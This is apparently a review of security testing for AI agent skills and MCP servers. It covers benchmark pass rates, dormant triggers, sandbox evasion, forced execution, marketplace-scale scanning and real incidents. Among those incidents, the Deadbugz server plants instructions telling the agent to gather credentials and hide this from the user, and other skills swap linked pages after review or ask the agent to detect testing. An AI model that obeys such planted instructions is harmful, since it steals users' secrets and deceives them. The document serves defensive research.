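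| Behaviour | Code injection | Prompt injection | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 92.3 | 83.0 | 98.0 |
| Credential theft | 94.0 | 89.4 | 97.0 |
| Remote code execution | 96.1 | 85.4 | 98.0 |
| Malware delivery | 92.1 | 85.7 | 97.8 |
| Persistence | 89.4 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| Reverse shell | 92.5 | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| Ransomware | 100.0 | 79.1 | 98.0 |
| Resource abuse | 98.7 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
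| Privilege escalation | 95.9 | 97.6 | 74.2 |
| Role hijacking | – | 82.0 | – |
| Safety bypass | – | 75.6 | – |
| Instruction override | – | 63.3 | – |
| System prompt leak | – | 70.4 | – |
| Goal hijacking | – | 68.9 | – |
| Content manipulation | – | 69.3 | – |
| All | 94.5 | 75.8 | 91.9 |

Code injection passed far more often than prompt injection, but most of the gap comes from the six behaviours aimed at the agent, which passed 72.0 percent of the time. The nine machine behaviours passed 88.2 percent of the time when delivered by prompt injection, only about six percentage points less than with code injection. The kind of behaviour therefore made more difference than the delivery route. Differences between individual machine behaviours in the prompt-injection column mean little because each figure is based on fewer than 50 candidates.

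These yields measure how often the judge accepted a candidate, not how often a tester would detect malicious behaviour. A candidate could fail because its payload was badly written, the agent ignored it, or the judge found its effect unclear. The judge was also checking for a known behaviour. It accepted 69.3 percent of the content-manipulation candidates, but a tester examining an unfamiliar skill wouldn't know which false claim to check.

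The simulated attacker's prompt injections passed 89.7 percent of the time when the skill's whole purpose served as the disguise, but only 62.5 percent of the time when the instruction was hidden in a comment, invisible characters or something similar.

### Why the benchmark favours sandboxes

Removing the candidates that failed the check favours detectors that use a sandbox. Nearly every code-injection sample that passed had already produced evidence within six minutes, in a Linux container, in response to an ordinary request. A detector that runs the sample under similar conditions will probably record the same evidence. Attacks that need a different machine, a longer wait or a less obvious request are more likely to have failed, so the benchmark contains too few of them.

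Prompt injection best illustrates how large this effect could be, because 414 of its 1,714 candidates failed. Suppose a sandbox detector catches 95 percent of the 1,300 that passed. If all the failures were working malware that stayed inactive, and the detector missed them too, its recall on the full set would be 72 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the failures were broken code. A script that stops at a syntax error is harmless, so it is correct to leave it out.

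Accepting refusals creates a different bias, because a detector that relies on system calls can lose a point for not recording harm that never happened.

Guo and colleagues checked the benchmark's real-world skills by reading them rather than running them, so these skills did not have to pass the sandbox check. But of these skills, Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate only on those with effects visible in system calls. Its 87 percent recall on them therefore does not measure how well it detects biased answers or other harm that appears only in the agent's output.

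Pandey and colleagues got different results without such a filter, running skills regardless of whether their files looked suspicious. Static analysis flagged 303 skills as threats and the sandbox runs flagged 44, with only 11 flagged by both. Nobody has confirmed all these labels, so some of the static findings may be false alarms. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offensive security tools, which may do nothing harmful until a user chooses a target. Still, a sandbox that seemed to catch nearly all threats in a filtered benchmark could catch a much smaller share in an ordinary collection.

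### One pattern in the real-world samples

Benchmark scores can mislead because of similar samples as well as filtering. Of the 703 real-world skills in MalSkillBench, 607 (86.3 percent) use dependency impersonation, the ClawHavoc trick of requiring a fake helper program, often a variant of "openclaw-agent". Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills.

Guo and colleagues' collection method may have increased this concentration. They started from public reports of malicious skills, then searched for others by the same accounts, which would tend to include many skills from each large campaign. Etteib and colleagues found a more varied mix among 82 hidden malicious skills, of which 34 (41 percent) were malicious installers. The two studies define their categories differently, but the contrast suggests that a detector's recall on one collection may not carry over to another.

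VirusTotal detected 88 percent of MalSkillBench's real-world malicious skills but only 22 percent of all its malicious skills, because it recognised malware delivery well but most other behaviours poorly. Only 12 of the real-world skills targeted the agent's role, goals, instructions or output, so a detector could miss all of them and lose less than two percentage points of overall recall. Testers can avoid being misled by the overall figure if they report recall separately for each behaviour.

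## Malicious code that stays inactive during the test

A payload that never runs leaves no effects to record, so a malicious skill can produce the same clean trace as a harmless one. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, the researchers ran 4,287 skills that a static scan had marked suspicious. Of these, 762 set off an alarm in the sandbox, and a manual review confirmed 157 of those as malicious. Most of the other 3,525 were probably harmless, but each container ran for at most 60 seconds, so some may have held payloads whose triggers never occurred.

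Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a payload may run only with a particular user input, credential, environment variable or outside service, or only after a delay. The table groups triggers by what the test lacks.

| What the test lacks | Example | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Enough calls or time | A server that changes its instructions after three calls | Continue the session for longer |
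| The right input | A payload that runs only when the user edits an existing presentation | Vary the tasks |
| The right machine or account | A password thief that first checks whether Firefox is installed | Add the software, files and accounts |
| A live remote server | A program that waits for the attacker's commands | Imitate the server, or force the program past the wait |
| An environment that looks real | A program that stops when it detects a virtual machine | Improve the sandbox, or use real hardware |

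### Deadbugz

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes productivity-suite, a malicious MCP server that the security company Pillar Security discovered in August 2026. The server offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it, and it counted each client's tool calls. After a client had made three calls, the server changed what it returned when the client next asked for the server's list of tools or one of its prompt templates. The new text contained instructions for the agent to look for login keys, Amazon cloud credentials, the user's command history and server settings, and to hide this from the user.

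An account on the code-hosting site GitHub had tried to spread the server by proposing changes to 23 unrelated projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of the proposals added the server's internet address to a project's MCP settings, and four pointed to a hidden script on the user's own machine. The other two would have listed the server in directories. GitHub showed none of the 23 as merged when Fogel reviewed them, and he doesn't report any stolen credentials.

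A tester who called each of the two tools once would have stopped one call too early. Repeating that test in a fresh sandbox would not have helped, because the server kept its call count in memory and a restart would have reset it to zero. To catch Deadbugz, a tester has to stay connected as the same client, make at least three calls, and then request the tool descriptions and prompts again.

Padilla's scanner for remote servers checks for changed tools, but it might have missed the change in Deadbugz. The check requests the list of tools, waits 30 seconds or makes one call, and requests the list again. Other parts of the scanner also call tools, so the number of calls might have passed three by accident. Even then, the check compares only each tool's name and argument format, and Deadbugz could change a description without changing either. The check also ignores changes that the server announces,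 and Deadbugz advertised that it could announce them.

Pillar's researchers triggered the change in the tool description with harmless text requests. Their test shows what the server sends, but not how often an agent would obey it. In the experiments by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, malicious tool descriptions worked in about half of the runs with one host and never with another. A tester may therefore need several runs to see an agent obey, even after passing the threshold, unless the changed description is enough evidence.

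The threshold was visible in the server's public source code, so a reviewer could have told the tester how many calls to make. This is a good reason to read the code before running it. But the operator of a remote server doesn't have to publish any code, and the threshold can vary. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a test server that switches to malicious weather tools at a random point, for example between the 5th and 15th call. If every point in that range is equally likely, a test of ten calls has a 55 percent chance of reaching the switch, and a test of fifteen always reaches it.

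An attacker could set the threshold at 1,000 calls to avoid triggering the payload during testing, but most users might never make that many calls either. Delaying a payload this way usually reduces the number of victims.

### The odds of meeting a trigger

Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of meeting the trigger, independently of the others. The chance that a single run misses it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* runs miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one run meets it is therefore:

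1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 30 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Published tests are near the left of this table. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once, and *Do Not Mention This to the User* describes three to five invocations per skill. According to Ji and colleagues, SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and uses about 14,100 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) per skill. At that rate, 300 runs of one skill would take almost 13 hours and use 4.2 million tokens.

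If all 300 runs are clean, the tester can be fairly confident that the trigger has less than a 1 percent chance of occurring in a run like those in the test. A trigger that rare can still cause a lot of harm. If users run a skill 10,000 times and the payload fires in 0.5 percent of those runs, it will fire about 50 times. A tester with 300 runs would have had a 22 percent chance of missing it.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and repeated tests often aren't. Suppose a payload runs only on machines with a cryptocurrency wallet, and one machine in a hundred has one. A tester who uses the same disk image 300 times has a wallet in every run or in none, so the later runs don't improve the chance of triggering the payload. A tester who ran the code once on each of 300 randomly chosen users' machines would have about a 95 percent chance of triggering it.

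Triggers that require several conditions are even harder to detect. If a payload requires a certain request, a certain file and a certain reply from a server, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being present, then *p* is 0.1 percent.

In the bottom row of the table, the trigger can't occur under the test conditions. For Deadbugz, this was true of every test that made fewer than three calls. A tester usually can't tell from clean results whether *p* is small or zero. More runs help if *p* is small, but only a different test helps if it is zero.

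### What Cohen's result rules out

A perfect test is impossible even in theory. Ji and colleagues cite a 1987 paper in which the computer scientist Fred Cohen showed that detecting computer viruses is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it is a virus.

The proof starts by assuming that someone has a checker that always finishes and always correctly classifies a program as malicious or harmless. An attacker could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if the result is "harmless", and does nothing if the result is "malicious". The checker misclassifies this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

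This applies to both static and dynamic analysis. Ji and colleagues conclude that no sandbox is guaranteed to expose every behaviour an attacker has set to run only under certain conditions, and that testers should aim to reduce the problem rather than solve it.

But the result implies very little about any particular skill. It shows that every checker must fail on some program, but that program could be a contrived one that nobody will ever publish. A checker could still be right about every skill on a marketplace. The result also sets no minimum error rate, so it can't explain why a detector misses 12 percent of real malware instead of 1 percent. Cohen's argument also allows for a checker that makes only one kind of mistake. A marketplace that rejected every skill would miss no malware, and one that rejected every skill it couldn't fully analyse would miss less than it does now, though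 it would also turn away harmless skills.

The proof doesn't weaken positive findings either. If a skill sends a decoy key to a stranger's server during a test, the tester has directly observed it. The proof only means that testing can't, in general, show that a skill will never do so.

In practice, testers run into simpler limits long before this one. Deadbugz depended on counting to three, and there is nothing undecidable about that.

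### Longer and more varied runs

The simplest countermeasure is to wait longer. Three of the tests on skills had time limits of 60, 300 and 900 seconds, so a payload that waited 20 minutes would have outlasted all of them. Running every skill for a day would catch that payload, but each skill would occupy a machine for the whole day.

Testers can sometimes skip the wait. The malware-analysis tool X-Force, for example, ignores a program's requests to pause. This works when the delay is in code the tester controls, but not when it is on a remote server, which has its own clock. It can also disrupt a harmless program that needs to wait for something.

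With a limited number of runs, varying the tasks is often better than repeating them. Suppose a skill has 20 functions and one of them contains the payload. If each run uses one function at random, 20 runs have a 64 percent chance of reaching the payload. If the tester plans one task for each function, 20 runs are certain to reach it, provided that using the function is the only trigger. Listing the functions is difficult, because the tester has to read the skill's files and can miss anything the author has disguised.

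### A more convincing machine

Some malware does nothing if the machine has nothing worth stealing. In *X-Force*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2014) examined a Windows program that steals passwords saved in web browsers. The automated sandbox Anubis had reported no behavior that seemed malicious. The program first checked for saved passwords and the Firefox browser, and stopped if they weren't there.

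Testers can solve this problem by adding the missing items, but they have to guess which ones matter. The usual home directory with decoy keys won't trigger a payload written for one company's internal software, and a marketplace would have no reason to install that software. A company that tests skills for its own staff can do better by copying the machines its staff use.

Other malware checks for signs that it is running in a sandbox. Any difference between a test machine and a user's machine can be a sign, including virtual hardware, the speed of certain operations and the lack of any history of use. Testers have removed many of these signs, but new ones keep appearing. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, found that the traces left by AI software can also distinguish real computers from sandboxes,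 and that imitating these traces convincingly takes substantial resources.

### Real hardware

A tester can avoid the signs of a virtual machine by running the code on a physical computer. In *BareCloud*, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel (2014) ran malware on ordinary computers with no monitoring software inside (called bare metal). They ran each sample at the same time in three conventional analysis systems, then compared its behaviour. If a sample was active on the physical computer but quiet in the other systems, it had probably detected those systems.

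The comparison had to ignore trivial differences, such as a randomly chosen file name. BareCloud therefore compares behaviour at several levels, beginning with whether both runs changed files or used the network, and continuing down to the particular file and operation. It averages the similarity across the levels and subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance. The final score combines the distances *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ between the real computer and each of the three other systems:

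score = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃²) / 3)

Kirat and colleagues tested this on 111 samples that they had confirmed as evasive and 119 that were not. With a threshold of 0.84, every sample that BareCloud flagged was evasive, but it found only 40 percent of the evasive samples. One reason is that a sample that behaved completely differently in two of the systems, but exactly the same in the third, would score √(2/3), or about 0.82, which is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, BareCloud found more than half the evasive samples, and over 98 percent of the samples it flagged were evasive.

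At the stricter threshold, BareCloud flagged 5,835 of 110,005 recent samples, about 5 percent, as evasive. The true number was probably higher, because this threshold missed many evasive samples in the first experiment.

In an earlier experiment, Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel ran 42 samples known to stay inactive in virtual machines, and all 42 showed their malicious behaviour on real hardware. Because they chose only samples with this trait, the result shows only that real hardware works against virtual machine detection. Running code on real hardware would not expose a payload that activates on the fourth tool call, for example, unless the test reached that call.

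Bare metal has three main costs:

- Each test needs a physical computer, and the tester has to restore its disk afterwards.
- With no monitor inside, BareCloud records only lasting changes to the disk and network traffic, so it could miss credential theft.
- Because agents vary from run to run, a tester would need repeated runs on each machine to tell evasion from chance.

Testing on bare metal may also matter less for skills than for conventional malware. Many people run agents inside containers or virtual machines for safety, so a skill that stayed inactive in all of them would fail to attack many of its intended victims.

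### Forcing the program past its conditions

Forced execution is more direct because the tester controls which path the program takes. X-Force first runs a program with random inputs and records each point where the program took one of two paths. In later runs, it forces the program down the other path at one or a few of those points. A program that skips a step often crashes because the data it needs doesn't exist, so X-Force supplies memory whenever the program tries to use an invalid address.

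One of the ten malware samples that Peng and colleagues studied, dg003.exe, normally waits for commands from its operator's server, but that server was no longer active. The sample used 129 library functions (ready-made code for tasks such as opening files) in an ordinary run and 252 with X-Force. The forced runs revealed several abilities that an earlier report by other analysts had not mentioned, including deleting every file on the disk. Peng and colleagues suspect that the earlier analysts missed these abilities because the server was sending only some of its commands at the time.

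This required 800 runs and about five hours for a single sample. On standard test programs, X-Force was on average 473 times slower than the monitoring tool it was built on. X-Force also can't explore every path, because the number of combinations grows too quickly.

False alarms are a bigger concern when most of the programs under test are harmless. X-Force can force a program down a path that no real input would produce. For example, if a cleaning skill deletes files only after the user confirms, forcing it past the confirmation would show it deleting files without permission, which it would never do in use. Forced execution is therefore a good way to find out what code can do, but the tester still has to check whether the code could do it in real use.

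X-Force was designed for compiled programs, so the scripts in skills would need a different tool. *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a newer system in which a language model writes rules for getting past each program's anti-analysis checks, then improves them using the results of each run. The system works with existing sandboxes, and in known malware families it exposed behaviour that had not appeared in ordinary runs. Bypassing only these checks should lead to fewer impossible paths than reversing arbitrary choices, but it won't help with a payload that runs only after a particular user request.

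### An agent that follows every instruction

None of these tools can force a condition to be true when it is written in prose, because the agent decides whether it holds. Most of SkillDetonate's misses occurred because the agent didn't follow a malicious instruction, so Ji and colleagues propose training a "force-execution agent" to carry out every branch of a skill's instructions.

An agent that follows every instruction would not miss payloads by refusing, but "every instruction" is hard to define. A skill may tell the agent to do one thing on Windows and another on Linux, or to publish a file if the user approves and delete it otherwise. The agent would have to try the alternatives in separate runs, and a skill with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 combinations. Following each branch at least once takes far fewer runs but can miss payloads that need a particular combination.

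The agent could make a benign skill look destructive by ignoring a condition, as forced execution can. It also could not bypass a trigger outside the instructions, such as a counter on a remote server.

A skill can also use the agent to detect the test. Ji and colleagues warn that a skill might instruct the agent to judge whether it is in a sandbox, to stop, or to leave out the malicious part. An agent that followed every instruction would need an exception for those that interfere with the test. Because a skill can detect the test through the agent, the tester should also record the agent's reasoning and messages. Few advertised tasks require a skill to know whether it is being tested, so a skill that checks for this deserves a closer look even if the run shows nothing else suspicious.

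## Testing whole marketplaces and code that changes after approval

Longer and more varied runs expose more dormant payloads, but a marketplace has to divide its testing time among tens of thousands of skills. It also has to decide how long a clean result stays valid, because an author can change a skill, or something the skill depends on, the day after a test.

### 98,380 skills in four stages

One way to save time is to read every skill and run only the suspicious ones. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Not Mention This to the User* both describe the largest study of this kind. In January 2026 the researchers collected skills from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and skills.rest, and narrowed them down in stages.

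| Stage | Method | Skills left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Copy the skills listed on both marketplaces | 98,380 |
| Static analysis | Search the files for 14 suspicious patterns | 4,287 |
| Sandbox run | Record system calls, files and traffic for up to 60 seconds | 762 |
| Manual review | Two researchers examine each skill | 157 |

In the static stage, fixed rules searched scripts for signs such as sending data to an outside address or reading an environment variable with "key" or "token" in its name. A language model read SKILL.md for hidden instructions and attempts to override the user. For the sandbox stage, the same model wrote typical, unusual and hostile inputs for each skill. The reviewers then ruled out 605 of the 762 flagged skills, most of which were legitimate tools such as credential managers and security testing programs.

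The other 94,093 skills matched no pattern, and the researchers ran only a small sample of them, to supply harmless examples for an evaluation. The sandbox otherwise received only skills that already looked suspicious, although a sandbox is most useful for skills whose files look harmless. Disguised skills like those that Ji and colleagues made might never have reached it. The sandbox also could not have confirmed payloads that stayed inactive for 60 seconds, so Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound.

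It is unclear how many malicious skills the study missed. Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and classified 93 percent as dormant malware. At that rate, the candidates would include about 3,850 more malicious skills, roughly 25 times the confirmed number. This is hard to believe, because the reviewers classified the rest of the sample as security tools or as attacks that need several sessions. They found no ordinary harmless skills, even though the static rules would match any script that reads an access key for a legitimate service.

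Some of the 157 may also be harmless. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed them again and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 risky but well-meant or unclear in intent. Liu and colleagues report that the marketplaces removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days, and treat this as independent confirmation. But only ten stayed up, so the marketplaces must have removed at least 24 of the 34 skills that Yang and colleagues judged benign.

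### The cost of running everything

The table shows how many days one machine would need to test the 4,287 candidates or the whole collection. The time for Truong-Le and colleagues is the maximum they allow for a sandbox run, so most runs would be shorter. The time for X-Force comes from a single Windows program.

| Method | Time per skill | 4,287 candidates (machine-days) | 98,380 skills (machine-days) |
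|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 119 seconds | 5.9 | 136 |
| SkillDetonate | 153 seconds | 7.6 | 174 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' sandbox | 300 seconds | 15 | 342 |
| X-Force | about 5 hours | 893 | 20,500 |

Reading the code first cuts the number of runs by about 96 percent. Liu and colleagues processed the whole collection in about 72 hours on one 64-core server.

A large marketplace could still afford to run every skill once. The tests are independent, so 174 machines could finish SkillDetonate's sweep in a day. At 14,100 tokens per skill, the sweep would use about 1.4 billion tokens, or about $2,800 at an assumed price of $2 per million. Forced execution, however, is practical only for a few skills that other tests have flagged.

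Keeping up with new skills is even easier. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days, an increase of about 350 a day. At 153 seconds per skill, one machine could test a day's growth in about 15 hours, although updates to existing skills would add to the load.

SkillsMP is harder to test because it now indexes more than four million skill files, which SkillDetonate would need about 19 machine-years to run. Testing identical copies only once would reduce this time. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from MalSkillBench's 703 real-world malicious skills, 193 were left. Recognizing near-copies can also save work. A single actor was behind 85 of Liu and colleagues' 157 skills, and these 85 shared 26 identical lines, so a marketplace that confirmed one could find the rest with a simple text search.

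A marketplace that can't run every skill could run a random sample of those that passed the static stage. SkillDetonate would take about five machine-days to test 3,000 of the 94,093. If it found no malicious skills in the sample, the whole group would probably contain no more than about 100 of the kind it can detect.

### Most alarms would be false

A full sweep would take more human time than machine time. Suppose 157 of the 98,380 skills are malicious, and a detector has a recall of 87 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, close to SkillDetonate's results. It would raise 157 × 0.87 = 137 correct alarms and 98,223 × 0.02 = 1,964 false ones, so only about 6.5 percent of its alarms would be right. At 15 minutes per alarm, one person would need about 13 working weeks to review them all.

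The next table compares this with other ways of testing the same collection. The rates in the last row come from Yang and colleagues. Cisco's scanner, used with a language model, did best in their test among the scanners that marketplaces use. It missed 4.9 percent of malicious skills and flagged 17.8 percent of benign ones.

| Test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
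| Run all 98,380 skills, 2% false positives | 137 | 1,964 | 6.5% |
| Run the 4,287 candidates, 2% false positives | 137 | 83 | 62% |
| Run the 4,287 candidates, 14.6% false positives | 137 | 605 | 18% |
| Read all 98,380 skills with the best marketplace scanner | 149 | 17,484 | 0.8% |

The third row is more realistic than the second. The candidates all contain something suspicious, so a detector will probably flag more of them by mistake than it would in an ordinary collection. In Liu and colleagues' sandbox, 605 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates (14.6 percent) set off an alarm. The calculation also overstates how well running only the candidates works, because it leaves out any malicious skills outside that group.

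The full sweep does so badly because malware is rare in this collection, at 0.16 percent compared with the 8 percent Koi found on ClawHub. For even half its alarms to be right, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 700. SkillDetonate's test included too few harmless skills to measure a rate that low.

A second, different test could remove many of the false alarms. Running SkillSentry on the 2,101 skills flagged in the full sweep would take about three machine-days. With 95 percent recall and a 4 percent false-positive rate, it would leave about 130 correct alarms and 79 false ones if its errors were independent of the first detector's. The errors probably aren't independent, because a harmless skill that handles credentials in an unusual way could trigger false alarms in both.

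### A link that changed after review

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated how a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR published brand-landingpage, a skill presented as a tool for building web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR got it accepted into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub and advertised it on Instagram. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by the marketplace skills.sh all rated it safe.

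The skill included an instruction for the agent to set up Stitch by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai, a site that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the genuine documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for the agent to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, but no one has confirmed this, and the company was launching its own marketplace of vetted skills at the time.

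Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill file. Its instructions are to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever is missing, and avoid bothering the user with technicalities. An honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, since the real Stitch is on a Google site.

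A sandbox run before the switch, however long, would have recorded no harm either, but it would have shown the agent visiting stitch-design.ai and following the instructions there. A tester could then have checked who owned the site, or at least noted that the approval depended on a page that someone else could rewrite.

### Clones that became malicious

Criminals used a similar delay in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who cloned the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a nearly identical name.

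| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's source code |
| 5 July | The first installs appear on skills.sh, with the skill files still clean |
| 6 July | Malicious code enters another part of the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to seven skill folders |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs finds the skills while running a large batch of them |
| 2 August | The skills and repositories are offline within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

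By then the several skills in the family had more than 1.7 million installs combined on skills.sh. This is not a count of users, and some of the skills directed agents to one another. The payload searched for up to 127 files on a Mac or Linux machine, including login keys, cloud credentials and settings for AI coding tools.

Running the skills in Zenity's sandbox exposed the campaign by recording the payload download and credential collection. The malicious skills had been available for three weeks, whereas someone had spotted each of the same attacker's two malicious Python packages on PyPI in less than two hours.

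A test on 5 July would have found nothing, because the skill files were still faithful copies of the originals. A test on 12 July could also have missed the payload if its task didn't require the agent to install or start Paperclip. The malicious command was in a secondary document that the agent was supposed to open only for those steps.

### Hashes and read-only folders

One remedy is to approve an exact set of files rather than a skill's name. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and changing even one byte produces a different fingerprint. When OpenClaw added VirusTotal scanning to ClawHub in February 2026, it began packing each skill into an archive with fixed compression settings and timestamps, then calculating the archive's hash. If the installer accepts only the approved hash, a changed version needs another review.

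This would have stopped the setup guide of 11 July from being covered by the clean version's approval. It would not have caught brand-landingpage, whose files never changed. A hash of the skill's folder alone would also have missed the malicious code added to another part of the Paperclip repository on 6 July. Approval therefore has to cover everything the skill installs, including packages and downloaded instructions. The marketplace could store its own copies of these and direct the agent to them, but honest authors would then have to submit every documentation change to the marketplace.

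If a skill is installed in a read-only folder, the agent can load the approved files but not change them. A packed skill then can't write its restored instructions into its own folder, and another skill can't tamper with its files. Skills that save settings need a separate folder for their data, and an attacker could write instructions there. A read-only folder also doesn't stop an agent from reading a hostile web page.

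### Retesting after approval

A changed hash is a good reason to run a skill again, and testers can use the changed files to choose the task. For the Paperclip clones, the new file was a setup guide, so the obvious test would have been to ask the agent to install Paperclip. An agent repeating the tasks from the first review might never have opened the guide.

A change to a linked page doesn't alter the skill's hash, so the marketplace also has to retest skills that seem unchanged. OpenClaw's February plan included daily rescans of every active skill. Rescanning the same files can catch malware that has since become known, but it won't detect a change to a linked page unless the scanner opens the link. Running the skill again can detect the change, because the agent visits the page as part of its task.

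Running all 65,175 ClawHub skills every day at SkillDetonate's speed would occupy about 115 machines full-time. A marketplace could use less computation by recording every outside address that a skill used in its first test, downloading those pages each day, and rerunning the skill only if one had changed. Web pages often change for harmless reasons, so a change should lead to a new test rather than an alarm. An attacker could defeat both methods by showing the old page to the marketplace's machines and the new one to everyone else.

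### Monitoring on the user's machine

Monitoring in daily use doesn't require the tester to guess the trigger or imitate the user's environment. If a payload runs on the fourth tool call or only on one company's machines, the monitor is already running when that happens. However, real secrets are then at risk, and an alarm after the upload is too late to protect them.

VirusTotal (2026) offers a monitor for OpenClaw called VT-sentinel, which watches the folders an agent uses and scans new files as they appear. It can quarantine known malware and block suspicious programs. By default, it checks instruction files such as SKILL.md only by their hash, to avoid uploading private prompts. A hash lookup can't recognise a malicious file that nobody has reported yet.

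Such a monitor may also have very little time to act. The Paperclip setup guide contained a single command that downloaded the payload to a temporary folder, ran it and deleted it. A file scanner would have to finish checking the payload before it ran. A monitor that restricts connections can also intervene later, when the program tries to send out the stolen credentials.

Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from users' machines. TechRadar notes that people who had installed the Paperclip clones still had to delete them by hand. Zenity Labs recommends searching network logs for connections to the attacker's server and treating any machine that ran the payload as compromised. An agent could reduce the danger by checking the hashes of its installed skills against a list of withdrawn ones each time it starts.

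### What marketplaces do now

Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP or skills.rest, the two marketplaces in the 98,380-skill study. ClawHub uses its own tools and also NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. The marketplace skillmd.com uses SkillSpector, Cisco's scanner and its own simple checker, while skills.sh relies on three outside services whose code isn't public. The four scanners that Yang and colleagues could examine in detail all work by reading files.

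ClawHub's current procedure, described in OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, checks whether a skill's contents and the access it requests match what users would expect from its description. OpenClaw's own system, ClawScan, evaluates findings from SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard. The result is a status such as "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious", with a separate rating for how much power the skill has. ClawHub also rejects skills that contain compiled Python files, because AI-Infra-Guard can't inspect them.

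The procedure doesn't include a test in which an agent uses the skill. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) describes a Docker container, but the container is meant to isolate the scanners and the model that judges their findings. The current audit page doesn't mention the daily rescans announced in February and no longer lists VirusTotal among the audit's components.

If ClawHub has dropped VirusTotal from its audits, it may catch conventional malware less often. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14 of them. ClawScan took VirusTotal's results into account, which may explain part of the agreement between the two.

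SkillSpector has the opposite problem of flagging too many skills. Yang and colleagues collected its reports on more than 84,000 ClawHub skills and found that it advised against installing 45.8 percent of them. Users who followed this advice would give up nearly half the marketplace, so ClawHub has good reason not to treat it as final.

Scanners also often disagree. Xiong and Zhang found that three scanners ClawHub was using in June disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. In a group of 276 skills, the scanners caught between 22 and 61 percent of those that human reviewers thought needed attention, a broader category than malware. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners and found only 33 skills that all five flagged.

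Other users' opinions offer little help, because 78 percent of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that the new scanning had not blocked, and OpenClaw removed them after Unit 42 reported them. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs. Another evaded both ClawScan and VirusTotal because its author had made a file larger than the scanners would examine.
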